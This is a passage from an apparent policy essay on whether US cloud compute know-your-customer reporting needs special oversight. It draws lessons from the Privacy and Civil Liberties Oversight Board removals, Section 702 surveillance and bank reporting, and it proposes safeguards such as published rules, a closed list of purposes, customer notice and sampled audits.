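The board adopted a policy on what it could do without a quorum. In May 2025 it published a staff report on airport security officers' use of facial recognition, which earlier members had begun to examine years before. But staff cannot replace members, who vote and sign dissents. The last Section 702 report adopted by a quorum appears to be from 2023, before the changes Congress made in 2024. *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that EPIC has sued to obtain the surveillance court's March ruling, which could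 provide some of the information missing since the 2023 report.

### Where the lawsuit stands

On 21 May 2025 Walton ruled that removing LeBlanc and Felten was unlawful. He accepted that the board's statute contained no express limit on removal, but found that its structure and purpose clearly implied one. He also held that such a limit was constitutional for this board and ordered the board to treat both men as members.

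The government appealed, and three judges on the D.C. Circuit appeals court suspended Walton's ruling on 1 July. They wrote in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025) that Congress must use very clear language to limit a president's power to remove officials. Courts had occasionally inferred a limit, but only for bodies that decide cases, such as a commission that ruled on war claims, whereas the Privacy Board analyses and advises. LeBlanc and Felten warned that the board would have no quorum without them. The judges replied that the Supreme Court had recently let removals at other agencies stand during litigation despite a similar warning.

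In August 2025 the Justice Department argued on appeal that if Congress had meant to limit removal when it thoroughly rewrote the statute in 2007, it would have said so expressly, according to MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025). Three weeks later the fired members argued in their own brief that Congress had deliberately insulated the board by adding fixed terms and deleting the "pleasure" wording, according to MLex's *PCLOB members tell US appeals court Congress insulated board from presidential control* (2025). The government probably has the stronger argument, because Congress knew how to write an express limit on removal and had written one for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914. But the members' argument better fits Congress's reason for rewriting the law, which was that the White House had controlled the first board too closely.

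*Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reported that the appeals court had put the case on hold in October 2025 until the Supreme Court decided a dispute over the FTC. The Supreme Court ruled in June 2026, but the Privacy Board's case was still undecided in mid-November, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the judges to side with the fired members. By then the appeals court was working out what the FTC ruling meant for small bodies. *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026) reported that a panel considered removals at two little-known boards on 17 November.

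Walton's order remains suspended in the meantime. Even if the removed members won, only LeBlanc would now return to the board, because the extra year that Felten could have served ended on 29 January 2026. LeBlanc and Williams would still be one short of a quorum.

### What *Trump v. Slaughter* decided

The FTC case began when Trump dismissed two of the commission's Democrats in March 2025. The law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump did not accuse them of any of these, but told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

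On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, six Supreme Court justices held that the limit on removing FTC commissioners was unconstitutional. They overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to impose it. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who must be able to dismiss the people who exercise it. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them for large sums, so the majority had no doubt that its power was executive.

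The Privacy Board does none of those things, and Roberts left some room for bodies like it. He wrote that an agency exercising "no part of the executive power" need not fall under the rule, and that Congress may create independent agencies to assist with its own work. He also cited an earlier case that described investigating and informing as possible ways to aid the legislature. But he added that Congress may not "foist" such agencies on the president.

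It isn't clear which side of that line the board falls on. Walton had called its investigative powers an aid to Congress. The government answered that reading agencies' files and advising the president are executive work. Both descriptions are accurate, because Congress kept the board inside the executive branch and made it report to both the president and Congress. That mixed role helps the board see agencies' records but makes its members' tenure harder to defend.

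The appeals court may not need to settle this, since the government wins if the 2007 law does not limit removal. The same court does not read *Slaughter* as abolishing every limit. On 10 November, in *Abramowitz v. Lake*, Judge Pillard (2026) upheld a law that bars officials from removing the director of Voice of America, a government broadcaster, without a separate board's approval. But Congress had spelled out that requirement, and the director runs one broadcaster within a larger agency, whereas members of the Privacy Board have no express protection and report only to the president.

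### Accountability and the dismissible watchdog

The argument for at-will removal is that voters elect the president and should know whom to blame when the executive branch does something badly. If officials can defy the president and keep their jobs, they and the president can blame each other. Roberts added that officials who are independent of the president are still subject to politics, because they tend to become more dependent on Congress.

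This argument has some force even for a board that only advises. Its members are unelected, yet they can read some of the government's most sensitive files, and a majority of three can influence what Congress does about an intelligence programme. If they are careless or partisan, someone should be able to replace them. A president who does so openly has to defend the decision to voters.

However, a watchdog is of little use if the person it watches can dismiss it. FedManager's *Supreme Court Narrows 90-Year-Old Limits on Presidential Removal Power* quotes Slaughter's complaint that the ruling lets presidents fire watchdogs. The first Privacy Board was a fair test of the arrangement Roberts considers proper, since the president supervised its members and could dismiss them at will. It ended with White House staff rewriting a report on the White House's own programmes.

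The power to dismiss members can do damage in two ways. Members may soften their criticism to keep their jobs, which is almost impossible for outsiders to detect. This danger may have been modest on the Privacy Board, where members served part-time and two of them, Felten and LeBlanc, told Walton that they earned more elsewhere. The members in 2014 had no express protection from removal either, and a majority of them still told the Obama administration that one of its main surveillance programmes was illegal. Actual dismissal is more damaging, because it stops even fearless members from publishing anything in the board's name.

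The accountability argument is much stronger for the FTC than for the Privacy Board. The FTC can fine a company, and voters should be able to hold someone responsible for that. The board has no power to fine anyone or order an agency to change a programme. It supplies information about surveillance that voters and legislators need to judge the president. The president's own officials control nearly everything else they hear on the subject, so giving the president the power to cut off the board's information makes the president less accountable.

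In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor asked why the majority would exempt only agencies that influence monetary policy. On the day it decided *Slaughter*, the Court preserved protection from removal for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of its distinct historical tradition. A new watchdog could not rely on a test based on tradition, however good the practical reasons for protecting its members.

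### Overseers the president cannot dismiss

After *Slaughter*, Congress has a reason to look outside the executive branch if it wants an overseer of secret programmes who is protected from dismissal by the president. An inspector general found the errors in the Carter Page applications, but the president can dismiss inspectors general too. Trump removed more than a dozen in January 2025.

Federal judges have the most secure tenure, since only impeachment can remove them. But they rule only on cases and applications that others bring them, and cannot search an agency's files for problems.

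The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, is closer to what the Privacy Board was meant to be. The president appoints its head, the comptroller general, to a fifteen-year term, but only Congress can remove that person early. The Supreme Court held in 1986 that because Congress has this removal power, the comptroller general may not exercise executive power. A watchdog that only investigates and reports can do its work without executive power, and *Slaughter* appears not to rule out such a body.

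The GAO's weakness is its limited access to intelligence records. It can sue an agency that withholds records, but not when the records concern activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence. Congress could change that law, although presidents would probably resist giving a legislative office an enforceable right to intelligence files. The Privacy Board had more access partly because it belonged to the executive branch, which also made its members easier to remove.

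A connection with Congress does not guarantee an overseer's head protection from removal by the president either. The Copyright Office is part of the Library of Congress, yet Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal* reports that the administration is asking the appeals court to let it remove the office's head while she challenges her dismissal. An overseer's independence depends more on the law on who appoints and removes its head than on the name of the institution it belongs to.

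The president cannot remove state officials. They disagree about how much independence federal watchdogs should have, and twenty states filed a brief supporting the government in the Privacy Board case. State officials also have no general right to see federal secrets. A state regulator could examine what a cloud provider collects about its customers, but would find it very hard to learn what federal officials did with the provider's reports.

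## Does the comparison between surveillance and compute reporting hold?

A watchdog for compute reports could lose its members as easily as the Privacy Board did. Whether compute reporting needs a special watchdog at all depends on how closely it resembles secret surveillance. The case for treating the two alike goes like this:

1. Surveillance oversight failed because of its structure. The agencies held the facts, the overseers heard mainly from the agencies, and the people affected did not know enough to complain.
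2. Reporting by cloud providers to the government would share that structure.
3. That structure tends to let officials use information more widely than the law authorised.
4. Compute reporting therefore needs different oversight from what surveillance had.

### Whether structure was to blame

A defender of the surveillance system can blame events rather than its design. The 1978 arrangements ran for more than twenty years before the government used them to collect records in bulk. That change followed the attacks of 2001, under a president willing to act outside the statute and with technology that its drafters had not foreseen. A differently designed overseer might have yielded to the same pressure.

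The September 11 attacks explain why the phone-records programme began, but not why the surveillance court took until 2013 to explain its legal basis. Better evidence that the structure of oversight mattered comes from cases in which one feature of it changed. Secret judges accepted the government's reading of "relevant" for years, but all six appeals judges who later heard from an opponent rejected it. When a company argued its own case before the surveillance court in 2022, it won. These cases are few, and much else had changed by then, including public opinion of the NSA. They support the modest claim that secret and one-sided proceedings let a mistake last longer than it otherwise would, which is nearly all the argument needs.

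### Where compute reporting differs

The claim that compute reporting would share this structure is easier to dispute. Most customers who can afford to train a large model are companies with lawyers, and they are better able to challenge the government than someone whose phone records are in a database. But the identification duty in the 2024 proposal would also have applied to much smaller customers. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024) warned the Commerce Department that providers would probably keep copies of passports and similar documents to prove they had checked them, which could endanger journalists and dissidents. The training reports would have covered only foreign customers, who cannot vote in US elections and have weaker constitutional protection.

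Even a rich company can object to a report only if it knows about it. The proposal was better than most surveillance law on this point, because the Bureau of Industry and Security defined a provider's customer identification programme to include how the provider would notify customers about the disclosure of their identifying information. But this definition leaves open whether a provider would tell a customer about each report or just put a general warning in its terms of service.

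Compute reports would also contain identity and usage data, but not the contents of a customer's files. This makes the harm smaller but doesn't make oversight easier, as the phone-records programme showed. The proposed reports also covered much more than an invoice would, including information that would be very valuable to rival companies and hackers. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) lists the expected computing power and dates of a training run, information about the model, and the customer's cybersecurity practices, including past breaches.

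The most important difference is that the technical conditions that triggered a report would have been public, unlike the surveillance court's interpretation of Section 215. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents cloud, hosting and domain-name companies, still objected that the department planned to issue those conditions without first asking for comments. The underlying definition was also vague, and the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that its reference to disinformation could cover almost any model that produces text or images. Officials can settle the meaning of a vague public rule in private letters, so publication helps only if the published conditions alone determine when a report is required.

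Finally, providers can sue in open court. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition's comment included arguments that providers could use in a lawsuit. The coalition said that the department had no real evidence that identity checks would work, had doubtful authority under the emergency-powers law, and had badly underestimated the cost. The department assumed 20 minutes and $39 per check, while the coalition cited a survey in which banks spent between $500 and $4,500 per review. Bank reviews are probably more thorough than most cloud checks would be, so the true cost may lie well between the two estimates. Robert Litt, James Clapper's former general counsel, also argued in public that the reports would conflict with the Stored Communications Act. Nobody outside the government was in a position to challenge the phone-records programme publicly in 2006.

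But the right to sue is weaker under the rule in force since November 2026, because the rule is part of the export regulations and the export-control statute exempts most Commerce Department decisions from the usual law on public consultation and judicial review. A company could still bring a constitutional claim. Providers also tend to sue over their own costs. If reporting costs them little, they may have no more reason to defend their customers than the phone companies had.

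### Where compute reporting could be worse

The Center for Democracy & Technology objected that, under the 2024 proposal, reports would have gone to the government without a judge or even a subpoena. Even a deferential judge has some value, because the surveillance court wrote opinions that the government later released, and a system without a judge would produce no such record. Critics of the court may still think that such a judge is hardly better than none.

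Congress also has no committee whose main job is to supervise compute reporting. The subject would be divided among committees that deal with commerce, banking, foreign affairs and intelligence, each of which has larger concerns. One advantage is that most of those committees work in the open and hear from lobbyists on several sides. The department itself planned little supervision. According to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, it estimated that monitoring compliance would take two full-time employees.

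The government publishes yearly totals for Section 702 targets and for the FBI's searches for information about Americans. But when it explained the 2024 reporting duty, it did not commit to publishing how many reports arrived or which agencies read them. Without that information, outsiders could not tell whether the system was growing.

Secrecy would also have more supporters in compute reporting than in surveillance. A target of surveillance who found out about it would usually want to make it public. A company planning a large training run does not want competitors to know, so the company, its cloud provider and the government might all prefer secrecy. Export-control law already shields much of the information in licence applications from public disclosure, for understandable commercial reasons.

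Compute reporting would share some of the structure of secret surveillance, because officials would depend on providers for the facts and outsiders would depend on officials. It would not begin with secret law, although some could develop later.

### Whether use tends to widen

Officials have also come to use surveillance information less widely in some cases. The NSA gave up part of its upstream collection in 2017, the FBI now runs far fewer searches for information about Americans than it did in 2022, and Congress banned bulk collection under Section 215. Some of the growth in use was lawful and public, as when Congress added drug trafficking to the permitted purposes in 2024. Someone who looks only at scandals will overestimate how often information spreads beyond its original purpose.

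Most of those reductions, though, followed a leak or the discovery of violations, so it matters whether anyone would discover problems with a compute rule. Tracing a hypothetical rule over ten years helps show where each kind of failure could occur.

Suppose that in 2027 the United States requires cloud providers to report any foreign customer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and allows officials to use the reports only to investigate hacking. On Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their maximum speed, a training run of that size takes about 70 million chip-hours and, at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, costs about $140 million. Nine customers qualify in the first year, and officials read every report.

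In year 2, one provider's billing software treats a company's subsidiaries as separate customers, so a job split between two of them never reaches the reporting threshold. The provider certifies in good faith that the system works, a mistake like the one the NSA blamed for its alert list. A more cautious provider reports every large foreign job because the law punishes missed reports but not unnecessary ones.

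In year 3, developers now spend much of their computing budget on running finished models to produce data for training new ones. Officials decide that producing this data counts as "training". This reading is sensible because developers could otherwise move most of their work outside the rule, but it also covers customers who thought they were only running a model. A provider can challenge the new reading if the department publishes it, but the department creates secret law if it instead sends the reading to the five largest providers in confidential letters.

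In year 5, after a serious cyberattack, the FBI asks for copies of all the reports, and the department agrees. Then the officials who screen foreign investment ask for them too, because the reports show which foreign companies are growing fast. Their reason is good but unrelated to hacking. A customer that knew about the original report would not know about the copies. The real 2024 proposal already left room for something like this. The Bureau of Industry and Security asked for comments on whether providers should send warning signs of malicious activity to "another relevant department or agency".

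In year 7, a senator learns at a closed briefing that trade negotiators have been using the reports. She cannot give examples in public because the reports contain trade secrets. An inspector general begins a review, but the president dismisses him before he finishes it.

In year 10, the threshold is still 10^26 operations. If the price of computing has halved every two years, the job that originally cost $140 million now costs about $4.4 million. A foreign carmaker, a film studio and a university hospital all pass the threshold, and the department receives thousands of reports a year, although nobody decided to monitor ordinary businesses.

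This last problem could affect the real rule of November 2026. Reaching its threshold now takes about 330 of Nvidia's B200 chips. If each chip's performance doubled every two years, about ten chips would be enough after ten years. The government can raise the threshold at any time, but officials have to remember to do so.

An invented history can show that a failure is possible but not how likely it is, because its author chooses the events. An optimist could write one in which a provider wins a lawsuit in the third year and the department raises its threshold in the fifth. Executive Order 14110 did tell the department to update its technical conditions as necessary. The only detailed American plan for reporting training runs lost its legal basis before any provider had to file a report. A reporting system that has already run for decades is a better guide to what is likely.

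### What bank reporting adds

Compute KYC takes much of its design from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. The Act makes banks and other financial businesses keep records and file reports, which now go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. A bank files a currency transaction report when a customer pays in or takes out more than $10,000 in cash in a day, whatever the reason. It files a suspicious activity report when it suspects a crime, which requires judgement.

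FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million cash reports from about 335,000 registered businesses and other filers. Officials at 464 federal, state and local agencies can search the reports through FinCEN's tool, and some federal agencies also use their own systems. Together they ran more than 63.9 million searches that year without needing a judge's approval. By contrast, Congress has fought for years over whether the FBI should need a warrant for a few thousand Section 702 search terms, although those searches can return the contents of people's messages.

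Federal law forbids a bank to tell a customer that it has filed a suspicious activity report, and protects the bank from lawsuits over the filing. The ban is meant to stop money launderers from being warned and moving the money, but it also prevents a customer whose bank misunderstood a payment from correcting the mistake. In this respect, bank reporting is closer to secret surveillance than the 2024 compute proposal was.

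#### Whether the reports are useful

Investigators say that bank reports are useful. FinCEN reports that in fiscal year 2025, 88.6% of the cases IRS criminal investigators opened involved a main suspect who appeared in at least one bank report. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because with more than 20 million cash reports a year, many business owners will appear in one whether or not it is useful. A better measure is the share of investigations that began with a bank report, which was 11.7%. The IRS also cites a 98% conviction rate in cases that used the reports, but federal prosecutors win the great majority of their cases anyway.

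FinCEN's survey of about 1,400 users found that 91% considered the data valuable. The bureau admits that low response rates may limit the survey's usefulness. People who found the data useless may well have been less likely to answer.

Government auditors have had trouble finding firmer evidence. After more than fifty years of bank reporting, the government has much better data on how many reports are filed than on what they achieve. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies usually do not track whether suspicious activity reports help them, so FinCEN cannot tell banks which reports are worth filing. In February 2024, GAO was still calling for a consistent way to track the results of efforts against illicit finance.

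The GAO reported in December 2024 that law enforcement agencies had looked at only a small percentage of banks' cash transaction reports. *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (regreport.info, 2024) gives the figure as about 5.4% between 2014 and 2023. The Treasury set the $10,000 reporting threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. If it had, the threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and banks would have filed at least 90% fewer reports in every year since 2014.

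When the Supreme Court upheld the cash-reporting rules in 1974, two justices in the majority wrote that a significant extension of them would raise difficult constitutional questions. Inflation then extended the rules without anyone having to decide on it, because the $10,000 reporting threshold was worth less by 2023 than $1,400 had been in 1972.

#### Criticism and repair

Congress and the Treasury have also widened bank reporting deliberately. The Patriot Act of 2001 added intelligence work against terrorism to the purposes of the Bank Secrecy Act. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, recounts that in 2025 the Treasury cut the threshold for reporting cash transactions to $200 for certain money-transfer and cheque-cashing businesses near the Mexican border, then raised it to $1,000 after public criticism and a lawsuit.

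Criticism in Congress has grown since 2024. That March, the Republican staff of a House subcommittee reported that after the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, the Treasury had circulated material to banks that suggested searching customers' payment messages for words such as "Trump" and "MAGA". If so, officials were using a system designed to detect money laundering to look for people by their politics, although the investigation of the attack was legitimate.

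The Cato Institute's May 2026 testimony, *Modernizing the BSA for Financial Crime in the 21st Century*, criticizes a "complete lack of oversight" on the government's side. It notes that only 0.013% of suspicious activity reports concern terrorism, and that banks most often file because they are unsure where a customer's money came from or because a transaction fell just short of the cash threshold. Rare reports can still matter. By FinCEN's count, 15.1% of the FBI's active international terrorism investigations were linked to at least one bank report. "Complete" is also too strong, because much of the evidence against the system comes from the government's own auditors.

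Lawmakers and regulators show signs of correcting the reporting rules. According to congress.wiki, an unofficial guide to legislation, a Senate bill would raise the cash reporting threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that the Treasury may raise thresholds itself and consider how long a bank has known a customer. Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports that FinCEN has also dropped a six-year-old plan to collect details of much smaller cross-border payments. The government had published that plan, so critics could attack it before it took effect.

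### Which precedent fits better

| | Secret surveillance | Bank reporting | 2024 compute proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the data | Communications companies, under orders | Financial businesses, under a general duty | Cloud providers, under a general duty |
| Meaning of the rules | Partly secret, especially before 2013 | Public | Public, but vague |
| Judge's approval | Required for most programmes | None | None |
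| Notice to the person concerned | Rare | Forbidden for suspicious activity reports | Some, in an unclear form |
| Yearly totals | Public | Public | No commitment to publish |
| Main source of growth | Secret interpretations and new laws | New laws and inflation | Never took effect |

Bank reporting is the better guide to how a compute rule would work from day to day. In both, private companies screen their own customers under a published rule and send reports to a civilian department. Banks already have the likely problems, such as unnecessary reports, a threshold that nobody updates, and little evidence of results. Egan and Heim add two more from banking history. Banks largely ignored the reporting rules until regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. Bank customers also learned to split cash payments to stay below $10,000, much as an AI developer might split a training run.

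The surveillance record is more useful for understanding what happens after the reports arrive. If intelligence agencies receive copies, or the Commerce Department adopts a classified interpretation, the people who could correct a mistake will not know about it. Bank customers at least know that their banks file reports, even if they cannot find out about reports on themselves.

Neither precedent involves as few companies as compute reporting would. The technology blog Interconnected contrasts more than 4,000 American banks with the handful of cloud providers that matter for AI. With a high threshold, those providers might file a few dozen reports a year, which officials could read. Large numbers of bank reports go unread because thresholds are low and there are many filers, so the problem isn't inevitable. But fewer people would watch a rule that produced so few reports, and a few large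 providers could more easily reach private understandings with the department about what the rule means.

The surveillance argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its original one. Compute reporting needs protection against secret interpretations and undisclosed sharing, as surveillance did. It also needs protection against slow, public growth, but the surveillance cases provide much less guidance on that.

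### Build it, refuse to build it, or trust the department

People who accept most of this still disagree about what to do. Some would build a reporting system with safeguards. Egan and Heim argue that reports could warn the government of sudden advances in AI. They would start with a threshold near the computing power used for GPT-4, which only a handful of models had reached in 2023. Some critics of the 2024 proposal shared its aims. The Center for Democracy & Technology wanted the department to drop the automatic reports or confine them to companies outside the Stored Communications Act. It also wanted the department to make providers promptly destroy the documents Americans had used to prove their status. Friedman (2024) reports in *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* that Microsoft asked for less data collection.

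The main risk of this approach is that the safeguards may not last as long as the database. A president left the Privacy Board without a quorum within days, while the surveillance it reviewed continued. Someone who supports a reporting system because of its safeguards has to consider whether it would be acceptable without them.

Others conclude that the government should not build the system at all. Decentralists, who think that concentrated power is more dangerous than most of what it might prevent, worry that large providers may capture the regulator. The blog Interconnected predicts that compliance duties would make the biggest clouds bigger and notes that Microsoft and OpenAI had promoted the idea, though it still supports customer reporting. Decentralists also worry that the government may capture the providers, because a state that knows who is training large models and can order a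 provider to cut them off has a great deal of control over who may develop AI. Allison and Triolo expected even American allies to be wary of that power, partly because Europeans still resented the surveillance that Snowden had revealed.

Opponents of the 2024 proposal also argued that it would not work. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition cited a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, which concluded in 2023 that identity checks on foreign customers were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign hackers. This is a serious problem for a rule covering every small server, since a hacker can rent one with a stolen identity, but it matters much less for training runs that cost tens of millions of dollars, because a customer who spends that much is hard to hide.

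The decentralists' argument about power is stronger than their argument about concentration. According to Allison and Triolo, three American companies already had about two-thirds of the world market for rented computing infrastructure in 2024. Refusing to create a reporting duty would not disperse that market, and the companies would still decide privately whom to serve. A decentralist can reply that once the government relies on a few large providers as checkpoints, it has a reason to keep them large. This is plausible but hard to test before a reporting system exists.

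The remaining option is to treat compute reporting as ordinary regulation. The Commerce Department would consult the public, companies would sue if it went too far, and auditors and congressional committees would check the results. Supporters can cite the 2024 proposal, since the department published its draft and companies and civil-liberties groups identified the flaws within three months, without needing a leak. Bank reporting is a less encouraging precedent, because its auditors and critics also worked in the open, yet the cash threshold has not changed in more than fifty years.

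This option also assumes that the department will consult the public first, which it did not do for the November 2026 rule. Ordinary oversight is probably enough for a rule that produces a few dozen reports a year on large companies, if the reports stay in the Commerce Department and the customers know about them. It becomes much less reliable once other agencies can search the reports, because the department's auditors and the committees that supervise it may be unable to see how those agencies use them.

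## Safeguards for compute reporting, tested against the record

Ordinary oversight may no longer be enough once compute reports spread beyond the Commerce Department. The surveillance record suggests a safeguard for each way that oversight could fail. Most of these safeguards would be easy for Congress to include at the start, but much harder to add after an agency has come to rely on what they would take away.

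### Publishing the rules but not the reports

Under Section 215, a secret interpretation of "relevant" governed nearly everyone's phone records for seven years. A compute statute could prevent a repeat by denying legal force to any interpretation the department had not published. This requirement would apply to interpretations of what size of job triggers a report and what words like "training" mean, and to letters telling one company how the rule applies to it. Providers could safely ignore a confidential interpretation, so officials who wanted companies to follow it would have to publish it.

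The 2015 duty to publish the surveillance court's opinions is weaker, because it lets the executive branch decide which opinions are significant. Freedom of information law comes closer, because it generally bars agencies from enforcing a rule that they should have published in the Federal Register and didn't. But it makes an exception for anyone who had actual notice of the rule. A confidential letter gives a company actual notice, so a compute statute would have to drop the exception.

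The export bureau has managed to interpret sensitive rules in public. Wiley Rein's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes a line of advisory opinions under which foreigners' use of software on an American server was not an "export", as long as they couldn't download the code or receive controlled technology. Even if the policy was a mistake, it was public, so lawyers could advise clients on it and the House could pass a bill to reverse the part about cloud computing.

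Individual reports need protection because the start date of a company's next training run would be valuable to its rivals. When a ruling depends on such details, officials could copy the method that the Bureau of Industry and Security uses for comments on its November 2026 rule. A company with trade secrets in its comment files a confidential version and a public one, and must cite the legal authority for withholding anything. The surveillance court's 2022 ruling on service providers shows how far redaction can go, because the government removed even the type of service. A useful public version of a ruling on compute reporting would identify at least the kind of customer and the kind of job.

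Customers can also evade a public threshold by staying just below it. If reports begin at 10^26 operations, a customer can plan a run of 9 × 10^25, or split a larger one between two providers. But a threshold could not stay secret for long, because staff at every provider would need to know it. The $10,000 threshold for reporting cash transactions at banks has always been public, and in 1986 Congress made it a crime to split payments to stay below it. A compute rule could also ban splitting, and require providers to count jobs from companies under common ownership together.

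Officials could still keep their detection methods secret, including the traffic patterns that make a provider suspect a split run, because these concern enforcement and do not change what the law requires. Detection will still be difficult. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) lists resistance to evasion among the unsolved technical problems and notes that neither Executive Order 14110 nor the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, had developed robust random spot-checks. A published rule could require providers to check some jobs just under the threshold at random, while keeping the selection secret. This would expose more customers to inspection, so the other safeguards would have to cover them too.

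### A closed list of purposes

Officials at 464 agencies can search bank reports. To stop compute reports from spreading in the same way, the statute could list the permitted uses and forbid all others, including passing a copy to another agency for an unlisted purpose. The department would have to propose any new use publicly and answer comments before anyone relied on it. An FBI agent investigating a particular company could still ask a judge for that company's records.

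The list of permitted uses has to be concrete. An auditor can check whether someone used a report to investigate an intrusion from a rented American server, but almost any use can count as "national security". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) had this problem. Once a provider had filed a report, the bureau could ask for more information about "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security", and the provider would have 15 days to answer. A foreign AI company's investors, customers and research plans could all fit that phrase.

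Tax records are a precedent for a closed list. In 1976, after the Nixon White House had tried to use tax returns against its opponents, Congress made returns confidential and specified who could see them and why. Congress has since added many exceptions, just as it added drug trafficking to the subjects of Section 702 surveillance. A closed list therefore probably won't keep a database to its original purpose for decades, but it does make each expansion happen in public, where opponents can learn of it in advance.

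Some new uses would be secret. An intelligence agency might want to match compute reports against intercepted messages, and could not realistically ask for public comments on the details. Ashley Deeks, a law professor who has worked on national security law in the White House, suggested in 2023 that Congress regulate high-risk national security AI somewhat as it regulates covert action, which the president must approve in writing and report to the intelligence committees. For compute reports, this approach would create a signed record of who had authorised a new use. It might not stop a bad use, because the members of Congress who were briefed could not object in public, just as Senator Rockefeller could not in 2003. Banning secret uses would be safer, and intelligence agencies could still seek a court order for a particular customer's records.

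### Telling the customer

A customer that sees a report about itself can correct errors, such as a chip count twice the true number or the wrong owner. The simplest way to allow this is for the provider to send the customer a copy on the day it files. This reveals little, since anyone spending $140 million on a run above a published threshold will expect a report. But customers cannot guess when other agencies receive copies, so they should be told about that too.

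If officials suspect that a customer is a front for hackers, they could ask a judge to delay the notice. The Stored Communications Act allows delays of up to 90 days at a time when, for instance, notice might lead someone to destroy evidence or flee. The same 90-day limit would suit compute reports.

Providers should send the notices, because the government has a poor record of sending them. The law requires prosecutors to tell defendants when they use evidence derived from Section 702 surveillance. From 2008 until October 2013, prosecutors told no defendants, because Justice Department lawyers had privately adopted a narrow view of what "derived" meant. The practice changed only after the Solicitor General, who had assured the Supreme Court that defendants would receive notice, learned that they were not receiving it. If a provider's notice went out automatically unless a judge stopped it,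 officials could not narrow the duty by reinterpreting it.

### The right to object

A right to object is of little use if objecting risks a large penalty, and few company lawyers would advise refusing a doubtful demand under the terms of the 2024 proposal. A provider facing a civil penalty could write to the Secretary of Commerce within 30 days to argue against it, but the Secretary, whose own department had proposed the penalty, would decide. The maximum penalty was $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For a $140 million training run, the maximum would be $280 million.

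Congress could instead let a provider or its customer ask an ordinary federal court to set aside a demand before complying, and suspend the deadline while the court decides. It could also borrow from the rules on national security letters, which the FBI uses to demand certain records without a judge's approval. A company that objects to the gag order in such a letter need only notify the government, which then has 30 days to go to court to defend the order. Under a similar rule for compute, officials who wanted more about a customer than the standard report contained would have to start the court case and pay for starting it.

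Providers also need a reason to challenge officials on a customer's behalf, and the U.S. Department of Commerce would have discouraged them from doing so. It could have exempted a provider from the identity checks if the provider ran a good programme against abuse. In deciding, the department would have considered whether the provider voluntarily cooperated with law enforcement, and it could have revoked the exemption at any time. A provider that depended on officials' goodwill for a valuable exemption would be unlikely to fight them for a customer, so customers should also have the right to sue.

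Customers cannot sue during a delay, though, because they don't know about the report, and the judge who approves the delay hears only the government. Patel and Koreh quote Representative George Danielson, who raised this problem in 1978 by asking who is "the counter-advocate when the Executive comes before the court". In a compute case, the counter-advocate could be a lawyer with a security clearance who represents the absent customer, reads the report and can appeal. Congress could require one at every delay hearing instead of leaving the choice to the judge, since a few dozen reports a year would produce very few of these hearings.

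The amici in the surveillance court lost most of their legal arguments, which is a reason to expect only modest results from a lawyer in a similar role in compute cases. But that lawyer could ask the provider what its logs contain. The provider holds the original records and is not part of the government, and the amici mostly lacked such a source of facts.

### An auditor who draws the sample

The surveillance court's judges did not discover the major violations themselves. An auditor therefore needs to be able to inspect compute reports without waiting for the department to disclose its own violations. The auditor would need direct access to the reports, to a log of everyone who opened or copied them, and to the systems of any agency that received a copy. The auditor could check every report if there were a few dozen a year, but would have to take a sample if there were thousands.

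Suppose officials have wrongly shared 3% of a large file of reports, and an auditor checks 100 of the reports at random. Each has a 97% chance of being clean, so the chance that all 100 are clean is 0.97^100, or about 5%. The auditor therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. If officials wrongly shared only 0.5% of the reports, that chance falls to 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%, so the auditor would probably find none.

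| Share of reports wrongly shared | Chance of finding at least one in a sample of 100 | In a sample of 600 | In a sample of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 95% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 0.5% | 39% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 45% | 95% |

A sample of 100 with no violations thus rules out little more than a violation rate well above 3%. These figures hardly depend on the size of the file, as long as it is much larger than the sample. In the NSA's 2011 review of internet messages, about 0.2% of the bundles contained a purely domestic message. If NSA staff had checked only 100 bundles, they would have had about an 18% chance of finding at least one such bundle.

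The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every violation they see. If they miss half, a true rate of 3% looks like 1.5%, and the chance of finding a violation in 100 reports drops to about 78%. An improper disclosure can look normal unless the auditor knows why the other agency wanted the report, so the log should record that reason for each disclosure.

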